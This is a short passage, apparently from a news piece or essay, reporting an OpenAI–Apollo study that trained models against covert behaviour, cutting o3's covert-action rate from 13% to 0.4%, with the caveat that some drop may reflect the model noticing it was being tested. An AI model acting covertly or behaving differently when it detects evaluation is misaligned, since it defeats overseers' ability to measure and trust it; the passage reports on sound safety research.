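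OpenAI responded by working with Apollo on a study, published in 2025, of training models not to act covertly. The training cut the rate of covert behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests, though the two teams warned that some of the fall may have come from the model detecting that it was being tested. OpenAI already employed people who worried about deceptive AI, so Apollo did not have to win over a hostile audience, and it relied on the company for access to the model. Outsiders without such an arrangement can run the same kind of test on a model they have downloaded. In 2020, the only models they could download were too weak to scheme.
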